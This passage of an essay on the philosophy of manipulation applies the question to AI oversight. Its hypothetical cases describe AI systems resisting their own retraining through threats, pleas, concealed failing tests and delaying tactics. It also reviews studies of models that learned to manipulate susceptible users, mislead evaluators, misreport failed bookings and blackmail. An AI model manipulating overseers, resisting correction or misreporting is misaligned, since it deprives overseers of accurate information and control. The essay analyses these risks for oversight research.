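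Jiang and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. They compared customers who admitted they did not understand a subject with otherwise identical customers who claimed to know it in some detail. An open-source assistant with a sales goal was 3.4 percentage points more likely to turn the claim of knowledge into a reason to buy than the admission of ignorance. Assistants can evidently use what people regard as their own strengths to influence them.

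If a weakness is any trait that lets a system predict and influence someone's decision, then Mara's readiness to accept good evidence is a weakness. The system knows that she changes her mind when she sees conclusive logs, so showing her the logs would exploit that weakness and count as manipulation, even though the argument is sound. A system that avoided manipulation would then have to withhold the information overseers most need. The account therefore requires a narrower definition of weakness, and there are at least three possible ones.

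One could define a weakness as a respect in which someone is worse off than ordinary people. The AI Act roughly follows this standard, since it protects groups whom the guidelines regard as more vulnerable than the general population. The standard excludes Mara's conscientiousness and respect for evidence, but it also excludes most of what threatens an overseer. Nearly everyone reads badly at eleven at night, and nobody can see a failed booking that the system conceals. The standard would also give the least protection to overseers whose judgement is normally excellent, because a system could exhaust them until their judgement was average without exploiting a weakness.

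Alternatively, a weakness could be anything that makes an overseer worse at deciding about correction. Fatigue, haste, undue deference and attachment all qualify. Respect for evidence doesn't count as a weakness, because the job consists largely of responding to evidence. Conscientiousness sometimes does. A good overseer gives problems time in proportion to their seriousness, and the forty trivial reports delay Mara only because she gives every report the same care regardless of how serious it is. If the defects had been serious, reading all the reports would have been part of doing the job well. A reviewer can judge how serious the forty reports are without knowing whether the original fault was real.

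The standard should compare Mara with a competent overseer who is rested, has enough time and can inspect the evidence independently. Independent inspection matters because even the best overseer would have to depend on the system for information if she had only Mara's access, so that dependence is not a failing in Mara. The system exploits a weakness if it chooses how to influence Mara because it predicts that she will respond differently from the overseer in the comparison. Someone also has to define competence, and an employer who cares mainly about avoiding downtime might define it badly.

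The remaining possibility is to use Mara's own standards, so that a weakness is whatever she would not want to influence her decision. This respects her judgement and takes account of things she may know about herself that no job description contains, such as that she gets migraines on Thursdays or agrees to almost anything after an argument at home. But she might also be proud of trusting the system, in which case her deference would not count as a weakness. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that, over long interactions, an AI system can influence people in small steps that they may not notice. A system that worked with Mara for a year could change the standards by which she judged its influence.

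The role-based standard is the most useful of these for oversight, because an organisation can write it down before a dispute arises and it covers the weaknesses that matter. Mara's own list could supplement it, preferably one she wrote before spending much time with the system. Even with both, a reviewer still needs some evidence of why the system chose its approach.

### Training a model to find the susceptible

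A system can learn to exploit people's weaknesses without anyone telling it to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system trained on human approval has an incentive to influence the people who give it. Williams and colleagues tested this a year later and showed that training can produce targeted manipulation. Their models are small and old by current standards, so the experiment doesn't measure what today's assistants do.

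They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round it talked to users played by a language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. They trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new model.

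In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users' profiles described them as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice.

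In another version, the profiles did not include the word "gullible" and differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. Liking red does not weaken anyone's judgement, so the colour was only a sign of who would reward the model. The model made more mistakes when the opening messages were identical and it had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

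The remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It also improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made the problem harder to see. They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This helped in some settings. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

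No real person took part, and some of the set-up was artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues also think paid annotators are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the person rating its answer. An overseer is more like a user, since the system has information about Mara's name, her habits and perhaps her calendar. If her approval fed back into its training, it could learn what works on her in particular.

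Later studies have tested parts of this with people. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments showed that a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics does not reliably predict how well it manipulates people. Counting suspicious phrases in Mara's messages would therefore be a poor way to judge how far the system had influenced her.

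Jiang and colleagues' study is the closest successor, although their assistants received a hidden goal in their instructions rather than learning one from feedback. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead and gave her lack of money as the reason.

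To isolate this effect, the researchers paired each such customer with one who said that money was not an issue. Fourteen models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine open-source models, the goal increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money trouble than for their counterparts, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for calm ones. The exceptions included two recent models, GPT-6.1-sol, which almost never pushed the goal, and GPT-5.4-mini, which sometimes pushed it but was less likely to use a customer's money trouble than her counterpart's financial comfort. A model can therefore follow a hidden goal without targeting vulnerable customers.

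Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect exploitation from the conversation alone, which is often all that a reviewer has. Their best detector read both the customer's message and the reply. Among replies that pushed the goal, it distinguished exploitation from ordinary salesmanship with 83 per cent accuracy. General-purpose language models reached at most 62 per cent. The detectors missed exploitation more often when the customer really was vulnerable, possibly because kind and exploitative replies mention her trouble in similar words.

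## Influence without care for reasons, and without intent

A kind reply may differ from an exploitative one in why the speaker chose the words, so some philosophers define manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method. Their accounts seem promising for the chosen argument case, where the system gives Mara a sound argument only because it predicts that this one will work. They are harder to apply to the learned flattery case, where the system has a warm manner but no aim concerning her decision.

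### Good reasons used as levers

In one of Gorin's examples, a man plans to tell an acquaintance an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She had good reason to trust him, and his arguments improved her beliefs, but Gorin thinks he was manipulating her throughout.

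In another example, Green is a presidential candidate who cares only about cutting greenhouse gases. She can't win on that issue, so she learns from polling experts which other policies are popular, adopts them whether or not she supports them, and argues for them persuasively. Once elected, she pushes through emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Even if the popular policies were also the right ones, so that people who voted for her platform acted on good reasons, Gorin thinks Green acted manipulatively because she chose the platform only for its popularity.

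The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later definition by Gorin of manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". Influence tracks reasons if it varies with what the target actually has reason to believe or do. Green's arguments varied with the polls, so she would have argued for worse policies if voters had preferred them.

Both examples combine a choice of method with concealment, since the man is preparing a lie and Green hides her main aim in office. Someone who thinks manipulation is hidden influence could therefore explain both by the concealment. The chosen argument better isolates the choice of method because no lie follows it and the system has no further plan.

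The word "deliberately" in Gorin's definition also needs interpreting. The system in the chosen argument case is indifferent to whether its argument is good, but it doesn't set out to depart from good reasons. If the definition required a wish to depart from reasons, it would exclude this system, but also Green, who would have been happy to find that every popular policy was right. The definition fits Gorin's examples only if "deliberately" covers knowingly using a method that ignores the quality of reasons.

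### Klenk's case against the trickery account

Klenk argues that defenders of the trickery account look for the fault in the wrong person. In one example, a politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins. Another politician makes sexist comments to provoke his opponents, because he expects their angry response to put off undecided voters. The first politician's voters accept good arguments for a true conclusion, and the second politician's opponents are right to be angry. Klenk thinks both politicians manipulate people, but neither tries to put them in a faulty mental state.

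A defender of the trickery account could add the standard that people should not act on insincere influence, and say that the first politician's voters failed to meet it. Klenk replies that this is nearly circular, because manipulation would then be the attempt to make someone break a rule against being manipulated. It is simpler to say that the politician broke a rule about how to influence people. But if her own conduct explains what went wrong, the account no longer needs a faulty state in the voters.

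The defender's better reply to this example is that the politician has tricked the voters, because they probably believe that she cares about the environment and she has encouraged that false belief. This reply works less well for the argument the system picked. Mara may have no view about why the system picked it, and she can check the logs without trusting the system.

Klenk also questions whether all trickery is manipulation. He imagines a case in which the evidence favours voting for Biden, but Bart trusts only sources that favour Trump. Kelly wins Bart over by appealing to his fondness for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. Kelly thinks a belief should rest on evidence the believer has, so by his own standard he has given Bart a faulty belief. Klenk is unsure whether this is manipulation, which is surprising because Kelly chose the donkeys for their effect on Bart, a kind of choice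 that Klenk condemns in his own account.

### Recklessness and indifference

In 2003 Marcia Baron, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, described manipulativeness as a character vice, an excess in how, when and how far someone tries to influence others. People with the opposite vice hold back when they should speak, for example when a drunk guest is about to drive home. Baron's account suits overseers, who want a system to tell them about a broken test but not to campaign for its own survival.

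In later work, Baron says that a manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how. He has too little concern for her as an agent who makes her own decisions, though he need not want her to reason badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that describing manipulation as a vice of excessive influence doesn't distinguish it from coercion. That matters little here, since overseers don't want a system to coerce them either. It matters more that a reviewer needs a further standard to tell how much influence is excessive.

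Klenk thinks a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it makes her more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognises them. Pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons, just as arguments can. An influencer can also avoid manipulating someone without caring about her goals. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine isn't manipulating passers-by, even if he only wants to sell it.

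Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls the manipulator's attitude "indifference" rather than carelessness, as he had earlier, because manipulators often plan their influence with great care.

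His earlier paper makes the idea exact with two conditionals:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer had chosen a method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

According to Klenk, someone manipulates if either conditional is false of him. Klenk adds the second to deal with a person who can influence Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. Every proof reveals reasons, so the first conditional could never be false of this person, however little he cared about reasons. But the second has the same problem if proofs are the only method he can choose. Overseers who let a system send them only machine-checked proofs would learn little about its attitude from the proofs. They would have to ask what it would do if it could influence them in other ways.

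Threats cause another difficulty because, as Klenk notes, a credible threat gives its victim a good reason to comply. If the system's threat gave Mara no reason to leave it alone, the threat wouldn't work and the system would try something else. The first conditional is therefore true of the threat, but only because the reason makes the threat effective. To tell whether an influencer cares about reasons, we have to separate a method's quality from its effectiveness.

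### Two questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can separate them by asking two questions about any message the system sends:

1. Would the system still send this message if it were equally effective but a bad reason?
2. Would it send the message if it were a good reason but ineffective?

A system that cares about reasons should not offer faulty evidence just because it would persuade, and it should offer sound evidence even when the decision won't change. Suppose, in the sound argument case, that the test had worked properly and the logs came from the wrong week, but Mara would have found them just as convincing. The system would not have sent them. Now suppose the logs are genuine, but Mara has already decided to retrain the system as a precaution. The system should still show them to her, because the next person who relies on the broken test will need to know about it.

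The answers are different for the chosen argument. The system would have used a bad argument if it had worked better, so its choice doesn't depend on the argument being good. If Mara had already decided to retrain the system whatever the logs showed, it would have had no use for the logs and would have looked for something else that might change her mind. The questions therefore distinguish systems by what they would do in other circumstances, which a transcript alone doesn't show.

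The first question needs some care, because a tie can hide how little a system values good reasons. Imagine that a system scores each message by the probability that Mara will leave it alone, and adds a small bonus *w* if the message gives a good reason. It will choose a bad reason whenever

p(bad) − p(good) > w

Let *w* be 0.05, and suppose the sound argument has a 70 per cent chance of success. If a misleading argument has the same chance, the system chooses the sound one and seems to care about reasons. If the misleading argument's chance rises to 80 per cent, the system switches. A reviewer should therefore ask what the system would do if the misleading argument were much more effective. A system that rules out misleading arguments before considering their effectiveness would never switch.

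The second question can be unfair to an honest system, which might replace a technical proof that Mara couldn't follow with a simpler one. Choosing an argument she can understand is part of showing her the reasons. So the reviewer should imagine that Mara would fully understand the message and still decide to retrain.

Klenk suggests a different check for AI systems, in which a reviewer works out what the system would have said to this user if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and compares that with what it did say. A discrepancy may indicate indifference. The check would expose the selected facts, because a system that aimed to show Mara the reasons would have included the failed tests. It would miss the chosen argument, since a system with that aim might have sent the same logs.

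The two questions also apply to the time of a message. In the case of the tired overseer, the reviewer can ask whether the system would have written at ten in the morning if Mara had been more careful and less likely to agree then. It would not have, so it fails the test on timing even though its argument is good. The sincere false forecast passes, because the system would not have made it if it had thought the forecast was false. Like the influencer's standard in the trickery account, the test misses sincere errors, including those of a system that overvalues uninterrupted service.

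Such questions usually remain hypothetical for people, but a reviewer may be able to test them on an AI system by restoring a copy to the moment before it wrote to Mara, changing one fact, and running it a hundred times. She could, for instance, give it logs that no longer prove anything and a note that Mara rarely checks dates. If it sent the logs as proof in 30 runs, its honesty in the real case would look less reassuring. She could run this test without knowing whether the original fault was real.

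The results would still need careful interpretation, because changing the logs might affect the system's behaviour in some other way. The system might also recognise that it was being tested, and Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate differed greatly depending on whether it said its situation was real. If the system has a preference for good reasons that gives way under pressure, a hundred low-stakes runs may not reach the point where that happens.

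### Manipulation without an intention

The two questions assume that the system selects a message for some purpose. In the learned flattery case it has no purpose, and philosophers disagree about whether influence without one can be manipulation.

Kate Manne's example of Joan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, weakens the usual requirement of intent. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks show her too little attention. The gifts seem to be an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne adds that people can manipulate even while consciously intending not to. Baron likewise allows that a manipulator may be unaware of what he is trying to do.

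Some philosophers would deny that Joan manipulates anyone. But even if she does, the example only shows that a manipulator may be unaware of her aim. Joan's gifts seem manipulative largely because we suspect she wants her relatives to feel guilty. The system in the learned flattery case has no such wish, even a hidden one.

Allen Wood goes further and allows that social institutions can manipulate people. In an advertising market, the campaigns that make people insecure might survive while the rest are dropped, even though nobody planned this. The comparison with a trained AI system is helpful but imperfect. People who work in advertising intend to influence customers, even if none of them intends the overall effect, whereas the developers who trained Mara's system may never have thought about overseers.

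Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, uses the example of the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android called Ava pretends to love an engineer so that he will help her escape, then leaves him to die. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson (2022), in *Manipulative Machines*, also consider an AI that persuades its keepers to free it. It seems natural to call such behaviour manipulation without first settling whether a machine can have intentions.

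However, simply dropping the requirement of intent would make the category of manipulation too broad. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University piece by the *Manipulative Machines* philosophers, describes a man called Daniel. Someone's influence fills him with a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him. Mud on a pavement is a simpler counterexample, since it can affect what passers-by do but obviously manipulates nobody.

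Pepp and colleagues respond that a machine's behaviour is manipulative only if the behaviour's tendency to influence people helps explain why the machine behaves that way. This condition excludes the mud, which is on the pavement because of the rain and would be there however people reacted. It can include an algorithm that shows people certain posts because such posts have kept them looking at the screen.

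The condition can't be a complete definition, because some influence that meets it isn't manipulative. A road sign is there because it tends to influence drivers, and a scientist publishes a proof partly because proofs convince people. Pepp and colleagues also need an account of which kinds of influence are objectionable. If they say the objectionable kinds are those that bypass rational decision-making, their account has the same problems as the bypass view. The condition still helps distinguish an accidental effect from one that has shaped the system.

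Klenk reaches a similar position by treating aims as functions. The function of a "watch next" suggestion may be to keep someone watching, whether or not anything in the software intends this. If its function does not include revealing reasons, the suggestion is manipulative on his account. He admits that this could make every generative AI system manipulative, which would not help overseers who want to know what a particular system may say.

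We can also separate whether the system manipulates Mara from whether she has been manipulated. Klenk argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever caused the injustice. Othello's belief that his wife had betrayed him would have had the same thing wrong with it if Iago had been a cyborg. On this view, an employer could set aside a decision Mara made while influenced by the flattery without deciding whether the system has a mind. But the employer would have to say what Mara was entitled to, such as an impartial report, and show that the system's warmth had deprived her of it.

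### How a manner can be learned

Whether the learned flattery meets Pepp and colleagues' condition depends on how the system acquired its manner. Suppose its developers paid people to rate customer-service replies, and the raters preferred warm ones. The system then became warm because warmth pleased the raters, and the effect of that warmth on overseers was an accident of training. The condition leaves open how to describe the relevant influence. It could be "making people judge the system favourably", which covers both the raters and Mara, or "making overseers leave the system alone", which played no part in the training.

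In a second history, overseers' own decisions determine which versions of a system survive. A company starts with 100 versions, half warm and half cool in manner, all with the same number of faults. Overseers retrain 40 per cent of the cool versions but only 20 per cent of the warm ones, because warmth makes them lenient. The company discards the original of every version it retrains, which leaves 40 warm and 30 cool versions. After two more rounds at the same rates, about 70 per cent of the surviving versions are warm. Warmth has spread because of its effect on overseers, although nobody aimed at this result. This case meets the condition on either description.

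A reviewer could use training records to tell these histories apart, and such records are often better evidence than a system's account of itself. She could check who gave the ratings, what they were judging, and whether decisions about correcting the system affected which versions were kept. This gives overseers a practical reason to keep their decisions about a system out of its training data, especially since a system can also learn which users are susceptible to influence.

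Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback and gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. Evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18.3 points on programming problems. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, but they learned, among other things, to pick or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

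If these results hold, they closely match the learned flattery, because the models kept whatever features won approval and those features also got errors past the evaluators. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later reviewed the code and argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The booking assistant that learned to report failed bookings as successful is separate evidence that feedback can teach a model to mislead, though its users were simulated.

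A model's flattery may have affected OpenAI's decision to release it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o much more inclined to flatter and agree with users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. It released the update anyway, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it, and began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. This diagnosis is plausible but not experimentally established, because OpenAI had made several changes at once.

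The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal are harder to interpret. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and some described the old model as a friend. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Attached users protested again, but OpenAI withdrew the model as planned.

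Users' attachment to GPT-4o may have contributed to the reversal in August, but they also complained that they had lost the model without warning and that GPT-5 gave worse answers. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its subscribers. The source of the attachment is unclear too. OpenAI had already undone the April update, and people can become attached to a model because it is useful or because they have talked to it every day for a year. The protests don't show that training on approval produced the manner users missed, let alone that GPT-4o aimed to stay in service.

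The attached users also did not decide whether to withdraw the model. A system's manner could affect Mara in the same indirect way if colleagues who had grown fond of the system asked her to leave it alone. A reviewer who read only the system's messages to Mara would find nothing wrong.

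## Views that reject a single definition

Some philosophers think manipulation takes too many forms for any definition to fit them all. For example, an AI system that threatens an overseer or hides test results influences her quite differently from one whose admirers lobby her on its behalf. Other philosophers think we can do without a definition, whether or not one exists. If either group is right, overseers can write rules about the influence they want to prevent without waiting for philosophers to agree on a definition.

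Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, illustrates the variety of manipulation with an ordinary morning. A woman sets her alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry herself out of bed. Her toothpaste contains a whitener that only makes it seem to clean well. She tells her daughter that getting dressed first will prove she is grown up, and sends a colleague a slightly exaggerated excuse for being late. Cohen counts all of these as manipulation, but it is hard to identify a feature they all share that an ordinary polite smile lacks.

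### A cluster of features

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the idea of manipulation has "combinatorial vagueness". People associate it with deception, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct, playing on non-rational impulses and inhibiting rational deliberation. In Ackerman's view, none of these is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative.

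Cohen develops this into a theory of manipulation as a cluster concept. He thinks acts of manipulation resemble one another as members of a family do, without any single feature common to them all. The more of the typical features an act has, the closer it comes to a standard case. He also thinks that seeing an act as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a machine, a metaphor he calls "mechanification".

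Cohen lists ten criteria. The table shows how they apply to the plea, made once, and to the case of the tired overseer. A score of 1 means a criterion clearly applies, ½ means it applies partly or doubtfully, and 0 means it does not apply. The scores are illustrative and are not Cohen's.

| Criterion | The plea | The tired overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | 0: the system asks Mara to reconsider | 1: it counts on her inattention |
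| Intensity of intention | ½: it asks only once | ½: it plans the hour of one message |
| Getting into the target's head | ½: it may arouse sympathy | 1: it predicts her state of mind and acts on the prediction |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | ½: only if sympathy is a weakness here | 1: it relies on her tiredness |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | 0: she can weigh the request | ½: this depends on how carefully she reads |
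| Non-transparency | 0: the request is open | 1: she does not know why it came so late |
| Effect on the target | ½: refusing may be unpleasant | ½: she may miss a gap in the argument |
| Influence for the influencer's sake | 1: the system wants to avoid retraining | 1: the same, if that is why it wrote |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | 0 | 0 |
| Low baseline expectation of influence | ½: few people expect software to plead | 1: she expects arguments, but not this timing |
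| Total | 3½ | 7½ |

This ranking seems right. It also allows for degrees, so a plea that appeared each time Mara opened the retraining form would score higher than a single plea. The last criterion helps explain why dressing smartly for an interview seems innocent, since interviewers expect it. But expectations change, so if every system began to plead before retraining, the pleas would come to seem less manipulative, even if they influenced overseers just as much as before.

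The totals are less informative than they look. Mara's tiredness is counted more than once, since it raises the score under at least three headings. An open threat would score nothing for non-transparency and might get a lower total than Mara's case, although most employers would find the threat more alarming. The score measures how closely an act resembles typical manipulation, not how much it harms oversight. Cohen also holds that the concept has no sharp boundary, so an employer who banned everything scoring above 5 would have chosen that cutoff herself.

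Cohen would probably resist adding up scores at all, since he thinks people recognise manipulation by something like perception. This may describe ordinary life well, but reviewers may perceive the same message differently. They may also be too quick to see manipulation behind a decision they dislike. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She thought they had inferred manipulation from consumer choices that were bad by the economists' own standards. Likewise, an auditor who would have retrained the system might conclude that it had manipulated Mara, when she had only weighed the evidence differently.

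The cluster account also implies that manipulation is very common. Cohen's *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) argues that the same act often involves both rational persuasion and other kinds of influence. For example, if the system puts the decisive log at the top of its report, it helps Mara follow the argument and also makes the argument more striking. Cohen also counts many kindnesses as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. His *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* adds that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case, so manipulation as such is not *pro tanto* wrong.

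That last inference is open to question, because different features could make different cases wrong. But Soares and colleagues forbid all attempts to manipulate programmers, which under Cohen's concept would include putting a nervous new overseer at ease. Anyone who accepts that concept would need to narrow the ban.

### Working without a definition

Anne Barnhill suggests a way to do this in her chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). For many practical purposes, she thinks, we can identify the specific feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. In the full calendar case, Mara's employer could set aside whether situational manipulation is really manipulation and decide whether to allow the system to make its own retraining more expensive, which is the feature that prompted the complaint.

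Barnhill's method works best when someone has already noticed the feature. If Mara never learns that the system held its message until eleven at night, a reviewer has no charge to analyse. The method also gives a system little guidance about a tactic that no one has complained about yet.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants rules that apply in advance and proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. He doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is good enough to identify what governments should regulate. In an earlier paper, quoted in The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, he called an act manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflective choice. The word "sufficiently" does not specify how much engagement is enough, so courts might disagree about whether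 the same plea manipulated Mara.

Sunstein acknowledges that such a right could be vague and too broad. He would therefore begin by prohibiting the most egregious specific practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. He compares these to theft. His proposal also covers "sludge", which means deliberately making an action harder than necessary so that fewer people take it. The full calendar and a plea that interrupts Mara whenever she opens the form are both good examples.

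An employer could copy this approach with a short list for messages and actions that bear on a correction decision:

- The system sends a report when it is ready, unless an overseer has asked for another time.
- A summary of test results gives the number of tests run and the number failed.
- The system states a preference about its own correction at most once, unless it has something new to add.
- The system does not reschedule work in a way that delays or raises the cost of correction without an overseer's approval.

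A reviewer can check most of these from logs, without first deciding what manipulation is or whether the system is faulty. The list will sometimes be too strict. For example, a trivial report sent as soon as it was ready could wake Mara at three in the morning. The list will also miss tactics that its writers did not foresee. Mara has until Friday to close such gaps, while regulators have years to close the loopholes that companies look for in consumer law.

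### Other rights that manipulation infringes

Anyone who lists prohibited practices still needs a reason for including each one. Sophie Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, looks for that reason outside the concept of manipulation. She says most philosophers think wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences someone's practical reasoning, a position she calls the Reasoning View and rejects. Her own Reductive View is that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the person has against interference.

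Gibert's argument relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse but seems to do no wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes several. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties, so that the price of a suit makes him willing to pay more for the rest. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts taking bad shots. Gibert thinks that neither the saleswoman nor the player wronged anyone, because their tactics infringed no right of the customer or the opponent.

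If this is correct, a reviewer can ask what Mara was entitled to instead of whether the system manipulated her. That would make it easier to explain why a salesman may do things that a system under review may not. A salesman doesn't violate a customer's rights by choosing which suit to show first, but an overseer has stronger claims on a system whose faults it is her job to find.

Parmer objects that people dispute the morality of many tactics used in courtrooms, sales and sport, so Gibert can't assume they are innocent. Even if they are, this may be because the conventions of a competition make an exception, in which case manipulation could still be wrong by default. He compares this with locking someone up, which is normally a serious wrong. A hostage taker has no complaint when the police lock him up, but it doesn't follow that locking people up is fine unless it infringes something else.

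Parmer also thinks Gibert has to invent rights as she needs them. In one of her examples, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer finds it arbitrary to assume this right while denying a right against manipulation, and he doubts that philosophers will agree on a list of rights any sooner than on a definition of manipulation.

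Massimo Renzo has also criticised the Reductive View, in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025). On his general account, a manipulator turns a person's capacity to act for reasons to his own ends, which suggests why one might resist the view. Suppose the system, without lying or hiding evidence, plays on Mara's vanity to get her to make a correct decision that she would have made anyway and that left her no worse off. Someone who agrees with Renzo can say that the system still misused her judgement. Gibert has to find another right that it infringed or accept that it did nothing wrong. If she replies that people have a right not to have others exploit their reasoning in this way, she comes very close to accepting the right against manipulation that she wanted to do without.

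Parmer's objection to inventing rights is weaker in a workplace than in moral philosophy. An auditor's right to see a company's accounts comes from a law or contract, and nobody needs a general theory of rights to enforce it. An employer can create rights for overseers in the same way. The difficulty is in drafting them, because an employer who grants a right "not to be misled" by selected facts has to specify which omissions are misleading.

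### What an overseer may claim

In 2003, Patricia Greenspan suggested that immoral manipulation is wrong because the manipulator breaks the terms on which he and the other person deal with each other. These terms differ from one relationship to another. Galletti, in *Etica della manipolazione*, similarly argues that a relational view best explains why manipulation is unacceptable unless it is justified.

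The same message can therefore be acceptable under one arrangement and not under another. Suppose Mara's employer appoints two systems to argue about the retraining, one for it and one against, and tells her that each will present only its own side. A system that reports only the favourable test results does what the arrangement requires, as a barrister does. If it is the only system reporting to her and she expects a balanced summary, the same report violates the terms.

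Greenspan also notes that people sometimes defend manipulation by subordinates because subordinates cannot pursue their ends openly. A system awaiting correction is subordinate to its overseers. A corrigible system still must not manipulate them, but its position gives overseers a practical reason to provide an open way to object and to read the objections. Otherwise, the system could report a broken test only by unacceptable means.

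Mara's most natural claim on the system is to undistorted information. The system must tell her what its evidence supports, without exaggeration, and include anything that would change a careful reader's view. The sound argument meets this standard. The selected facts and the exaggerated warning violate it, and so does the false forecast if the system knew it was false or had no good evidence for it. An honest, well-supported forecast that turns out wrong does not violate it. A single plea is acceptable if the system claims no more about its own wishes than it has grounds for.

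However, the threat and the full calendar can both work without distorting any information. To object to them, Mara needs a further claim, that the system will not make correction harder or punish her for it. In the case of the tired overseer, Mara has all the information, undistorted, and lacks only the energy to assess it. She would need a claim to consider the case at a time and in conditions that allow her to judge it properly.

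This third claim might also cover the learned flattery. Like Klenk's appeal to injustice, the claim does not require a reviewer to find an aim in the system. If the system's warmth makes overseers lenient, the employer could have another program rewrite its reports in a neutral style before Mara reads them.

None of the three claims counts against the chosen argument. The system gave Mara accurate, checkable reasons at a reasonable hour and put no obstacle in her way. She may want a system that would have told her the truth even if a falsehood had worked better. But that is a claim about what the system is like, and it is hard to say that this message deprived her of anything.

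People can usually waive their rights, so Mara can ask for reports at midnight because she works best then. But she supervises the system on behalf of customers and colleagues, so she may not be entitled to waive the right to accurate test results just because she trusts it.

### Developers' written rules

AI developers already write rules that resemble these claims. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave. Claude may influence people by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not offer bribes or use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic has in effect combined parts of the bypass, trickery and vulnerability accounts without choosing between them.

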